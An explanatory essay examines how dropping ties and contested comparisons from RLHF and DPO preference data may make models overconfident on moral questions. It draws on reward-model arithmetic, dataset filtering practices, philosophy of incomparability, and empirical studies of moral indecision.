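# What AI alignment loses when ties and contested comparisons are dropped from preference data

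## How human comparisons train a model, and which are dropped

Developers first train a large language model to continue text, then adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Part of this adjustment relies on human judgment. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train the model to give answers more like the ones people marked. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; new version September 2026), it is mainly used for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

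Some comparisons produce no clear winner because the annotators, the people who judge the answers, find neither answer better or disagree with each other. Developers often leave these cases out of training. Leaving them out probably does little harm when the question is which of two recipes reads better. But on a moral question, a tie or a split vote may be the most accurate record of people's views, and a model trained without such records might treat an open question as settled.

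### From five votes to a score

In an invented case, a woman writes that her father has motor neurone disease, wants an assisted death, and has asked her to help him arrange it. She asks whether she should. Answer A tells her that the choice is his and explains how to support him. Answer B advises her to hold off, look into palliative care, and find out whether he feels he is a burden. Of the five annotators who read both answers, three choose A and two choose B.

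A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a judgment of which is better. This pair is low-agreement because its annotators disagreed. Answer A's vote share, the fraction of annotators who prefer it, is 60%.

Developers commonly use such pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other.

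P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To match the 60% vote on assisted dying, a reward model needs a gap of 0.405. The formula assigns no probability to ties.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded judgments more probable. The penalty for each judgment, called the loss, is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). If all five votes go in separately, the average loss on this pair is 0.67 at a score gap of 0.405 and 0.93 at a gap of 2, so training favors the gap that reproduces the 3–2 vote. If only the majority verdict goes in, as one win for A, the loss is 0.51 at a gap of 0.405, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. Only the other training data and the developers' measures against overfitting limit the gap.

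Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023 that derives the score from the language model's own probabilities. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, write out the steps. The developers freeze a copy of the model as a reference. Apart from a term that is the same for both answers and cancels out, the score is

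r(answer) = β × log(p_new(answer) / p_ref(answer))

where p_new and p_ref are the probabilities that the model in training and the frozen copy assign to the answer. The developers choose β, which controls how closely the new model stays to the old one. The difference between the two scores goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the loss is the same as before.

When β is small, a model trained with DPO can match a 60/40 split exactly in its scores and still side with the majority almost every time it answers. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives a β of 0.1. If DPO fits the 60% vote perfectly, the score gap is 0.405, and dividing by β gives a change of 4.05 in the log odds between the two answers, which multiplies the odds by about 58. If the frozen copy was equally likely to write A or B, the new model writes A about 98 times for every 2 times it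 writes B. A true 50/50 split leaves the odds unchanged. Meta's recipe adds other terms to the loss, so the factor of 58 illustrates the mechanism and is not a measurement of Llama 3.

### Three ways to lose a disagreement

"Filtering" covers operations that do quite different things to the assisted-dying pair.

Dropping a tie removes one person's judgment. If a sixth annotator had found neither answer better, the dataset would lose her judgment and keep the other five.

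The usual tool for dropping divided pairs is an agreement filter, a rule that keeps a pair only if enough annotators chose the same answer. If the rule requires four votes out of five, it drops the assisted-dying pair, along with all five judgments. The reward model then has to extrapolate from other pairs to make predictions about assisted dying.

When five annotators split over a pair and only the majority's preference for A is recorded, the pair enters training as a win for A, just like a pair on which all five agreed.

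Of these methods, majority labeling may well distort the model's confidence the most, even though it keeps every pair. When a contested pair is deleted, the model extrapolates from other pairs, whereas training on the majority label rewards the model for being certain about a question that divided people.

### What developers did up to 2024

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought human comparisons to deep reinforcement learning. The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari players by showing people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. A person could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them. A tie counted as half a win for each clip, which pulls the two scores together. In a footnote about their simulated judge, the researchers remark that ties still carry significant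 information provided they are not too common. Pairs that people could not compare never entered the database, although "I can't compare these" is arguably the answer a moral dilemma is most likely to draw.

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators had to choose one of two answers, with no option for a tie, and then rate how much better it was: significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". The lowest rating therefore combines annotators who found the answers equally good with those who didn't know which was better. Meta built the ratings into the loss, so that stronger preferences required a wider gap between the two answers' scores. The resulting safety reward model matched the annotators' choice on 94.3% of the "significantly better" safety pairs but only 55.3% of the "negligibly better" ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Meta attributed the decline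 to annotators' subjectivity and the fine details that separate similar answers, and held that accuracy on the clearer pairs mattered most.

A year later, Meta trained Llama 3 using only pairs that annotators had rated "significantly better" or "better", for both the reward model and DPO, and discarded pairs with similar responses. This rule drops the judgment of an annotator who feels torn about assisted dying and rates response A "slightly better", but keeps that of an annotator with firm convictions who rates A "significantly better". It therefore favors firm convictions, which people can hold even on questions that deeply divide the population.

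Developers had a practical reason to drop close calls. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that most versions of DPO treat a marginal preference exactly like a large one, so a close call left in the data counts as a full win. Chen and colleagues tested the effect. They had a model write 32 translations of each sentence, then paired the best with the worst as a "clear" pair and the two closest in quality as a "tied" pair. They ran a similar test on summaries. All their best systems came from standard DPO on clear pairs alone, and adding tied pairs lowered performance. But standard DPO needs a winner, so one member of each tied pair was marked as better even though the two were nearly identical in quality. The experiment therefore shows that labeling ties as wins is harmful, not that ties are useless. With formulas that give ties their own probability, adding tied pairs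 did not lower performance.

Disagreement between people, unlike one person's weak preference, shows up only when several annotators judge the same material. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three annotators rate each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and added two more when the ratings differed by more than 2 points. They kept the three ratings closest to one another and removed the sample if even these differed by more than 2 points, which excluded about 10% of samples. Across all rounds of quality control, they excluded roughly half of all annotations. The researchers concede that some of the disagreement reflects real subjectivity rather than misunderstanding of the task, and they present the 2-point threshold as a compromise.

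The usual yardstick for such work is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who agree on 80% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.6. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a version that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. In HelpSteer2, the weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 at first collection to 0.706 after clearer guidelines and quality control, and to 0.791 after the final removal of samples. Some of that rise reflects better annotation, but some comes from removing ratings that disagreed, which raises agreement among those that remain.

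In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analyzed individual votes rather than averages. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators preferred opposite answers, unless every preference was slight. By this definition, 24% of pairs diverged in HelpSteer2 (kappa 0.389) and 39% in MultiPref (kappa 0.268), a dataset with four annotators per pair. Their HelpSteer2 kappa isn't directly comparable with the 0.791, because they worked with differences between scores. But the 24% is more than twice the share of samples that the filter removed, which suggests that averaging hid more disagreement than deletion did.

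### Pipelines of 2025 and 2026

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's next dataset, has over 40,000 pairs. Three to five annotators rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team kept the three closest votes and excluded the pair if these lay more than 2 points apart, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something. They then averaged the three votes and rounded the result. Pairs that came out at zero stayed in the public dataset, but the team did not train its reward models on them.

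Under these rules, whether a split over the assisted-dying pair ends in deletion or in a win for one side can depend on how many people voted. Suppose five people vote, with −2, −1 and −1 for A, and 1 and 2 for B. The three closest votes are the ones for A. They average −1.33, which rounds to "A slightly better", so the label doesn't reflect the two votes for B. In fact, if disagreement means the distance between the highest and lowest of the three votes, no panel of five can fail the check. The scale has no zero, so at least three votes must fall on one side, and votes on the same side are never more than 2 points apart. Smaller panels can fail. Three votes of −2, −1 and 2 span 4 points, so the pair is deleted. Three votes of −1, −1 and 1 pass the check, but their average of −0.33 rounds to zero, so the pair is dropped from reward-model training.

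The weighted kappa for the finished dataset is 0.890. Wang and colleagues credit this partly to removing outlying votes and high-disagreement samples, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) used mostly automatic filters to cut a much larger collection, 40 million public preference pairs, to 26 million. Fewer than 20 trained annotators checked a small part of the collection, with help from search engines and language models. They gave priority to pairs that language models had tagged as objective and uncontroversial, and discarded a pair when they could not tell which answer was better. By those tags, 6.2% of pairs were highly controversial and another 20% moderately so. For most of the collection, one automatic filter kept a pair only if its recorded winner matched the choice of a reward model trained on human-verified pairs, and that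 of either a set of language-model judges or the team's best current reward model.

For an experimental release, the team also trained on pairs from the discarded 14 million, with winner and loser swapped. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. When the recorded winner was the worse answer, the swap corrects a mistake. But suppose the label on the assisted-dying pair came from one of the two people who chose B. If the reward model has learned to favor A, that label looks like a mistake, and the procedure changes a minority vote for B into a vote for A, the majority's choice.

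Liu and colleagues had reasons to filter strictly. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to an earlier version of the data brought almost no gain, and in early trials, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as text format. They also admit that their protocol may not fully capture minority preferences. The test pairs they looked at had a strong preference signal, which limits what the benchmark gains can prove, because a benchmark made of clear cases can't measure what a model has lost on contested ones.

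### AI judges and written rules

Much of this newer data contains little human judgment. The Skywork team put every pair that humans had originally labeled into a first stage of fewer than a million pairs, so the labels on the other 39 million or so came largely from models. Researchers filter such labels in similar ways. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran a reward model over five open DPO datasets, some labeled by people and some by AI. In four of them, the model scored the recorded winner higher on only 70–80% of pairs. They suggest that some of the recorded choices may have been arbitrary, or made between nearly identical answers. They then built a smaller mixture without the pairs they considered noisy or redundant, and it beat the best of the five on key benchmarks.

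Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Academic studies find the two comparable, but the leading companies still treat human preference data as a "competitive moat". Automatic checks of correctness have partly replaced preference data in mathematics and programming, but no such check exists for advice about a dying father. Training a model to give such advice relies on human votes, AI votes, or written rules, as in constitutional AI, where a model judges answers against a list of principles.

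A written guideline can remove disagreement before annotators vote. The Skywork annotators followed a guideline that a language model had drafted for each pair instead of their own preferences, and Liu and colleagues say this practice may lose minority views. If the guideline for the assisted-dying pair is to favor the answer that respects the patient's autonomy, all five annotators may well vote for A, and an agreement filter would then have nothing to remove.

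### The argument to be tested

The worry about dropped comparisons comes down to four premises.

1. Developers routinely drop ties and contested comparisons, or overwrite them with a majority label.
2. Morally ambiguous cases, those on which individuals are unsure or informed people are divided, are over-represented among the comparisons that developers drop.
3. A model fitted to the remaining comparisons predicts firmer preferences than people actually have.
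4. This shows in the answers that the deployed model gives.

The first premise holds for Meta's Llama 3 and for the large open datasets. There is little evidence either way for other leading companies. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

The second premise is far less certain. Many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined came from length, format or an unclear prompt. The premise could still be true, because moral cases could be a small share of what developers discard and still be discarded at a higher rate than other cases.

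Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on MultiPref's combined labels. On average, it gave its favored answer a probability of 0.80 on pairs where annotators diverged and 0.79 on pairs where they agreed. The result is suggestive, but combining the labels had already removed the disagreement from the training data. It is therefore evidence about majority labeling and leaves open what happens when contested pairs are deleted.

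The fourth premise is independent of the third. At a β of 0.1, a model that has perfectly learned the 60/40 split on assisted dying still gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time, so one-sided answers from a deployed model are not enough to show that filtering caused them.

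## What a tie can mean

Suppose a sixth annotator marks the assisted-dying pair as a tie. Her reason for doing so determines whether dropping her vote removes a case of moral doubt. She may think the answers are equally good. One may be slightly better by her own standards, but by too little for her to notice. She may see that answer A better supports the father's right to choose and answer B better protects him from a rushed decision, but find no way to weigh one against the other. Or she may not know enough about palliative care to judge, so her tie is similar to a "don't know" in a survey.

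A single tie button records the same vote in all four cases, whereas Christiano and colleagues used separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare".

### Equal or incomparable

Economists define these states with one relation, "at least as good as", which they write as ≽. In the version that Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) use in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, the relation is transitive: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. A person can then stand in the following ways to two options x and y:

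- Strict preference for x, or x ≻ y: x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. (Strict preference for y is the reverse.)
- Indifference, or x ∼ y: both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold.
- Incomparability: neither holds. Many philosophers call this incommensurability.

Preferences are complete if no two options are incomparable. A reward model's preferences are necessarily complete because its scores are numbers, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The model can therefore represent indifference by giving two options equal scores, but it has no way to represent incomparability.

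Standard utility theory also assumes completeness. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a utility theory without that assumption. He thought it was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, since a reasonable person might decline to rank options that are very hypothetical or too complex to grasp. In his theory, if a person prefers x to y, then x has the higher utility, but a higher utility does not imply a preference. Bradley–Terry, by contrast, predicts a preference whenever two scores differ. Even scores consistent with every preference the sixth annotator has would therefore lead it to predict some she lacks.

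### The small-improvement argument

A tie may mean something other than equality. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the careers were equally good, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, but it doesn't seem to. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument. The argument is older than Raz's example. Andersson and Hsieh (2025) recount in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* that Luce published a version about preferences in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa, and that Ronald de Sousa discussed the argument in 1974.

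The argument also applies to the assisted-dying pair. Let A+ be answer A plus the phone number of a charity that supports carers.

1. The annotator finds neither A nor B better.
2. She finds A+ better than A.
3. She does not find A+ better than B, because a phone number does nothing to settle whether a daughter should help her father die.
4. So she was not indifferent between A and B.

The last step relies on transitivity. Suppose she were indifferent, so that A ∼ B. Since A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, it follows that A+ ≽ B. If B ≽ A+ also held, then A ≽ B would give A ≽ A+, but she thinks A+ is strictly better than A. So A+ ≻ B, which contradicts step 3.

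A Bradley–Terry model cannot fit this pattern. If the annotator would pick A+ over A 90% of the time and is evenly split between A and B, the model must give A and B the same score, so it predicts that she would also pick A+ over B 90% of the time. The model favors A+ over B only because of the phone number, which she considers irrelevant to the moral question.

Step 3 depends on the criterion the annotator uses to compare the answers. If, under her guidelines, she is judging which answer gives more practical help, the phone number might well decide the comparison. The argument is more convincing if she is judging which answer gives the daughter better moral advice.

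### Vagueness and ignorance

John Broome and several other philosophers accept that such ties persist when one option is slightly improved, but deny that this shows incomparability. They argue that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even after we count their hairs. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether A is better than B, worse, or equally good. Incomparability requires all three statements to be false, but on Broome's view none of them is determinately true or false.

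Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incomparability. His argument rests on his collapsing principle: if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. Suppose we improve answer A bit by bit until it clearly beats B. If the two start out incomparable, and "better" is vague, some versions of A along the way will be borderline. For these, it is false that B is better, and indeterminate whether the improved A is. By the collapsing principle, each of these versions is better than B, so none is borderline. Since "better" plainly has borderline cases, Broome gives up incomparability. Critics have produced a number of counterexamples to the principle. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, makes a more modest objection that doesn't need the principle. He holds that the small improvement argument can't distinguish incomparability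 from indeterminacy, whichever of them is real.

Ignorance can produce the same pattern. Suppose the annotator thinks one answer is much better than the other but has no idea which. On some scale, B is equally likely to be 10 points better than A or 10 points worse. Improving one answer by 1 point still leaves a 50% chance that it is the better one. Talking to a palliative-care doctor might give her the information she needs to resolve the tie, but would probably help less if she already knew the facts and was torn between two values.

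The dispute between Broome and his opponents matters less for training data than in philosophy. Counting a tie as half a win for each answer treats the answers as equal, which is wrong whether the tie comes from incomparability, vagueness or the annotator's own ignorance.

Chang draws a different conclusion from the argument. She thinks "better", "worse" and "equally good" leave out a fourth way of comparing things, which she calls being on a par. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is the more creative, and their creativity differs too much to be equal, yet comparing them makes sense. To show this, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, ending with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. That sculptor is comparable with Mozart, and Chang finds it implausible that one small step along the series could create or destroy comparability, so Michelangelo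 must be comparable with him as well. (Parity still counts as incomparability under the definition above, though Chang would not use the word.)

In Wlodek Rabinowicz's analysis, two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. If answers A and B are on a par in this sense, neither side of the original 3–2 vote is mistaken, and a majority label treats the majority's preference as required when it is only permissible.

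### Differences too small to notice

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, offers a simpler explanation of persistent ties. In his example, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. She is given 401 cups, the first with one cube's worth of sugar and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. She can't taste the difference between any cup and the next, so she is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she prefers the first because the differences she can't taste add up to one she can.

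In the simplest version of Luce's theory, a person prefers x to y only when the difference in utility exceeds a threshold δ:

x ≻ y if and only if U(x) − U(y) > δ

Preferences of this form are called a semiorder. The tie-aware Rao–Kupper model has the same kind of threshold in its probability formula.

A threshold can reproduce the small-improvement pattern without any incomparability. Let δ be 1, and let the annotator's utilities be 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.2 for A+. She notices that A+ is better than A because they differ by 1.2. But B is within 1 of both, so she marks it as tied with each.

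But a fixed threshold can't explain a tie that survives two noticeable improvements in a row. Suppose we improve A+ again, by enough for her to notice, and call the result A++. Each improvement is worth more than δ, so A++ is more than 2δ better than A. Since A was at most δ worse than B, A++ is more than δ better than B, and she must prefer A++. If she still calls it a tie, the cause could be incomparability, vagueness or ignorance, or a threshold that grows when the answers are very different in kind.

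### Telling the states apart by behavior

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that a person's choices can reveal whether she is indifferent between two options or unable to rank them. Economists had commonly believed that choices can reveal only complete preferences, since a person who has to choose always picks something. The usual consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires that if a person ever accepts x when y is available, she also accepts x whenever both are available and she accepts y. Eliaz and Ok's weaker condition allows for people who choose sensibly but can't rank everything.

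Ok and Tserenjigmid apply the idea to repeated choices. In one of their examples, a person picks x over y half the time and x over z half the time, but always picks y over z. If the even splits came from indifference, y and z would both be as good as x, and so as good as each other, and she would not always pick y over z. The even splits must come from something else, and Ok and Tserenjigmid suggest indecision. This is the small-improvement argument with observed choices in place of intuitions, where x is B, y is A+ and z is A.

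The test records only whether a person ever chooses an option, so someone who picks x over y 99 times in 100 counts as indifferent, although Ok and Tserenjigmid think an occasional mistake or change of mood is a more plausible explanation. The pattern the test looks for is also consistent with Luce's threshold. Finally, the test needs the same person to judge several related pairs, preferably more than once. An ordinary preference dataset can't provide this because it has only one vote from each annotator on each pair.

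Another approach is to give people a reason to declare a tie only when they are indifferent. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, showed 138 people 50 menus of gift cards and let them choose as many options as they liked. One menu, drawn at random, determined their reward. Anyone who had chosen everything on it received a random item. Anyone who had chosen only some of the items could pick one of those, but lost money by switching to something else. Choosing every option was safe only for people who didn't mind which they got. On menus of two, they chose both 16% of the time. The choices of 100 participants roughly fitted a complete ranking, and 83% of those rankings contained at least one indifference. So real indifference is common, at least among gift cards. An annotator faces no such consequences for pressing a tie button, and she can press it for any reason,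 including to finish sooner.

In moral choices, a tie may not mean indifference. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependent children. One group of 62 could answer "flip a coin", while another group of 60 had to choose a patient. On one of the 15 questions, 35 of the 62 chose the coin. If those 35 had been indifferent, similar people in the other group would have split about evenly, and the more popular patient would have received around 64% of that group's votes. Instead, 54 of the 60 (90%) chose that patient.

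Across all 15 questions, the more popular patient received 83% of the votes in the forced group. In the group that could flip a coin, that patient's share is 89% if the coin flips are dropped and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote. McElfresh and colleagues statistically rejected both methods as ways of recovering the forced vote. Forced votes are also an imperfect measure of people's values, but the comparison shows that discarding moral ties can make a majority look larger than it is when everyone has to choose.

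Many of the people who chose the coin evidently had a leaning but didn't want it to decide who lives. The researchers report that when two patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four, people forced to choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. A fifth possible meaning of a tie, perhaps a specifically moral one, is that the person sees a difference but considers it the wrong basis for the decision. The wording may have encouraged this response, since "flip a coin" proposes a fair procedure, whereas an annotator who marks a tie only says that neither answer is better. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models rarely take such an option when offered it.

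In a larger survey, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several explanations of indecision to the answers of each of 106 people who had used the coin at least once. A model in which people flip when the patients are too close fitted 29 of them best, and one in which they flip when both patients have strong claims fitted 22 best. The model nearest to incomparability, in which a person flips unless one patient is better on every feature, fitted nobody best. This is limited evidence against the view that moral ties are mostly incomparability, because each fit used only 20 answers, the patients had only three features, and a general-purpose neural network fitted 30 people better than any of the explanations did.

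### Ties in votes on language models

The largest public collections of ties come from arenas, websites where a user types a query, reads answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one or declares a draw. The site uses these votes to rate the models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three such datasets, covering ordinary text chat, web search and images, with a combined total of about 160,000 votes. Roughly 30–40% of the votes were draws.

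Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as a sign that the players are equally strong, and move their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues ignored draws when updating the ratings, but still tested the systems' predictions on every outcome, including draws. Prediction accuracy rose by about 1–3% in relative terms, for example from 43.9% to 45.0% with the Elo system on the search data. Omitting the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so having less data doesn't explain the gain.

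To find out what draws reflect, the researchers had GPT-4.1, a language model, rate 3,000 of the text queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. For example, two competent models asked for the capital of France will both answer Paris, so neither answer is better. The most subjective queries were, if anything, less likely to end in a draw.

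These results are about how to rate models, so they don't show that a reward model, which scores answers, should ignore ties. When two models both answer "Paris", the draw provides little evidence about which model is stronger in general, but it accurately records that the two answers are equally good.

Tang and colleagues also found almost no relationship between draws and how close the two models' ratings were. Draws were slightly rarer only among the 10% of votes with the widest rating gaps, with risk ratios of 0.89–0.96. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. Across pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, the tie rate had a correlation of −0.575 with the margin, meaning how far the winner's share of the decisive votes lay from 50%. Pairs with larger margins tended to have lower tie rates. The median tie rate was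 11.4% across all these pairs and 21.1% among those with a margin of at most 10 percentage points.

Lee analyzed pairs of models, so the quirks of individual queries average out over hundreds of votes. Tang and colleagues looked at single votes, where the query has a strong influence. But averaging can't fully explain the difference in their results, because Tang and colleagues also grouped their votes by rating gap, and a near doubling of ties between close models should have shown up there.

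Part of the answer may be that Lee's models differed more in strength. In the median pair of Lee's main analysis, the better model won 82% of the decisive votes. The rating systems that Tang and colleagues tested predicted the winner of only about 61% of decisive votes on text queries, which suggests that most of those models were close in strength. If so, closeness varied too little to explain much about ties. Tang and colleagues also measured closeness by overall rating, whereas Lee used the two models' head-to-head results. The studies probably also counted different votes as ties, since their tie rates were as far apart as 11.4% and 30–40%. Some arenas have separate buttons for "Tie" and "Both Bad", and two bad answers can come from models of very different strength.

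Lee discards ties in the main analysis, reasoning that they don't help show which model is better. That is reasonable for the purpose, but it widens the apparent gap between models. If a share t of the votes are ties, counting each as half a vote for each side multiplies the margin by 1 − t. Among the closer pairs (the tenth percentile), the margin was 13.3 points with ties dropped and 10.5 with ties counted as half votes, and the number of votes needed to detect the difference reliably rose from 186 to 300.

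For ties on everyday queries, the evidence counts against premise 2. A dropped draw is more likely than other votes to come from an easy question with a definite answer, and deleting a draw of that kind loses no moral disagreement. But arena users rarely ask moral questions, neither study separates out the ones they do ask, and a "subjective" query may be a request for a poem. Every question in the kidney survey was moral, and its results don't suggest that moral questions produce unusually many ties either. People chose the coin in about 30% of cases, which is no more than the share of draws in the arenas, although the settings are too different for a proper comparison. The moral ties differ in content, because in many of them people leaned towards one option but were unwilling to act on it. So moral cases may well be no more common among dropped ties than among other votes. If they are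 over-represented in what developers discard, they are more likely to be among the pairs that split annotators.

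## What disagreement between annotators can mean

Three of the five annotators chose answer A for the assisted-dying pair, and two chose answer B. The same 3–2 vote could come from annotators who hold firm and opposite views about assisted dying, or from five who are all torn and picked an answer only because the form required one.

Two things determine how people vote on a pair: how sure each person is, and whether people lean the same way.

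| | People lean the same way | People lean different ways |
|---|---|---|
| Each person is sure | Settled. Nearly everyone rejects an answer that helps a man forge his aunt's will. Votes are one-sided. | Divided. Convinced supporters and opponents of assisted dying judge the pair. Votes split, and people would vote the same way again. |
| Each person is unsure | Shared doubt. Most people would reluctantly give the kidney to the patient who drinks slightly less. Forced votes are one-sided anyway. | Scattered doubt. People lean weakly in different directions, or not at all. Votes split, and many people would change theirs on another day. |

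If the question is a moral one, every cell except "settled" is a case of moral ambiguity. But an agreement filter uses only the votes, so it tends to drop pairs from the right-hand column and keep pairs from the left, including cases of shared doubt, which it records as clear wins. For example, in the kidney survey by McElfresh and colleagues, votes were lopsided when participants had to choose a side. The filter would keep those votes, even on the question where most people chose a coin flip when they could.

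### Two camps or a coin toss

Suppose a forced choice splits a large population 50/50. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous votes can't reveal why. They score a person's real answer as +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for no preference, and assume that anyone with no preference tosses a fair coin when forced to choose. Three quantities then describe the population:

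- μ is the average answer, which gives the overall direction of preference.
- α is the share of answers that are really "no preference".
- τ is persistent disagreement. Each person has an average answer over many imagined repetitions of the question, and τ is the variance of those averages across people.

The share of forced votes for A depends only on the first:

P(vote for A) = (1 + μ) / 2

A given μ is compatible with any α and τ that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². When votes split 50/50, μ is zero, and three extreme populations produce identical votes. Researchers can tell these populations apart only by collecting data beyond the votes.

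| Population | Forced vote | Same person answers differently when asked twice | Chooses a tie if offered one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convinced camps (τ = 1, α = 0) | 50/50 | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone's preference changes from moment to moment (τ = 0, α = 0) | 50/50 | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference (τ = 0, α = 1) | 50/50 | 50% | 100% |

The same problem arises with a 60/40 split like the one over assisted dying. Here μ is 0.2, so α can be as high as 0.8. In that case, 20% of people prefer A, 80% have no preference, and nobody prefers B. Half of those with no preference choose A by chance, which brings A to 60%, and the other half account for B's entire 40%.

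Asking the same annotators twice recovers τ, because

(rate at which two different people disagree) − (rate at which one person disagrees with herself) = τ / 2

Giving annotators a tie option recovers α directly, but it can't separate changeable preferences from disagreement between groups that each hold a firm view. Repeating comparisons with the same annotators can separate those two, but it can't separate changeable preferences from ties that annotators had no way to report.

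The proof relies on assumptions that real annotators may break. An annotator who remembers her first answer may repeat it for consistency, which makes a random choice look like a real preference. People who would rather not choose also don't always choose at random when forced to. In the kidney survey, most of them evidently leaned towards the same patient. Saravanan and colleagues note that a biased or unknown rule for breaking ties makes forced votes harder to interpret, so their assumption that annotators break ties with a fair coin describes the favorable case.

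Developers could also ask annotators how confident they are. Annotators with firm opposing views should report high confidence, and those who are guessing should report low confidence. However, people use such scales differently, and a poorly designed scale can make the answers ambiguous, as Llama 2's lowest rating did. Reading behavior is another clue. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with others more often, which the researchers interpret as a sign of indecision.

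Knowing who cast each vote also helps distinguish real disagreement from random answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% favored equal treatment regardless of race and religion. The answers differed by group, with 73% of Malay respondents supporting the privileges and 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favoring equal treatment. Random answers would have split every group about evenly.

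Group membership doesn't always predict views so well. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts, and collected their demographics, values and other psychological traits. These traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the model allowed for combinations of traits. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation lay between prompts, which limits what any trait could explain. Still, a developer who records only age, education and politics would probably miss many groups of annotators who share a view. Linking each annotator's votes across related questions would be more informative.

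Small panels can also agree by chance. If five annotators have no preference and choose at random, at least four will agree 37.5% of the time. A filter that requires four matching votes out of five would therefore keep more than a third of these pairs and record each as a clear win. With five votes, the margin of error on a 50% vote share is about 44 percentage points. It falls to about 9 points in *DICES Dataset* (2023), where 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations for safety, but few developers could afford panels of that size for a whole preference dataset.

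### Asking the same moral question twice

Preference datasets lack repeated answers from the same person to the same question, but researchers have collected them for moral choices. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to recognize.

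One comparison split the votes 52.9% to 47.1%. Yet on average, participants gave their own more frequent answer 86.4% of the time, whereas random answers would have given about 60%. These figures imply, roughly, that two answers from the same person differed a fifth of the time and answers from two different people differed half the time. That puts τ at around 0.6, closer to a population divided between two firm, opposing preferences than to one answering at random, although people on both sides still often changed their answers.

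Three other comparisons were meant to be uncontroversial, and over 99% of the votes went to the same patient. Participants also repeated their own answers at least 99% of the time. So people can agree almost completely on a life-and-death question. The contested comparisons all involved a conflict between considerations, such as more years of life for one patient against more dependents for the other.

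Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found the same pattern among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed it least when seven of the eight features favored one patient, and more often when the features favored different patients.

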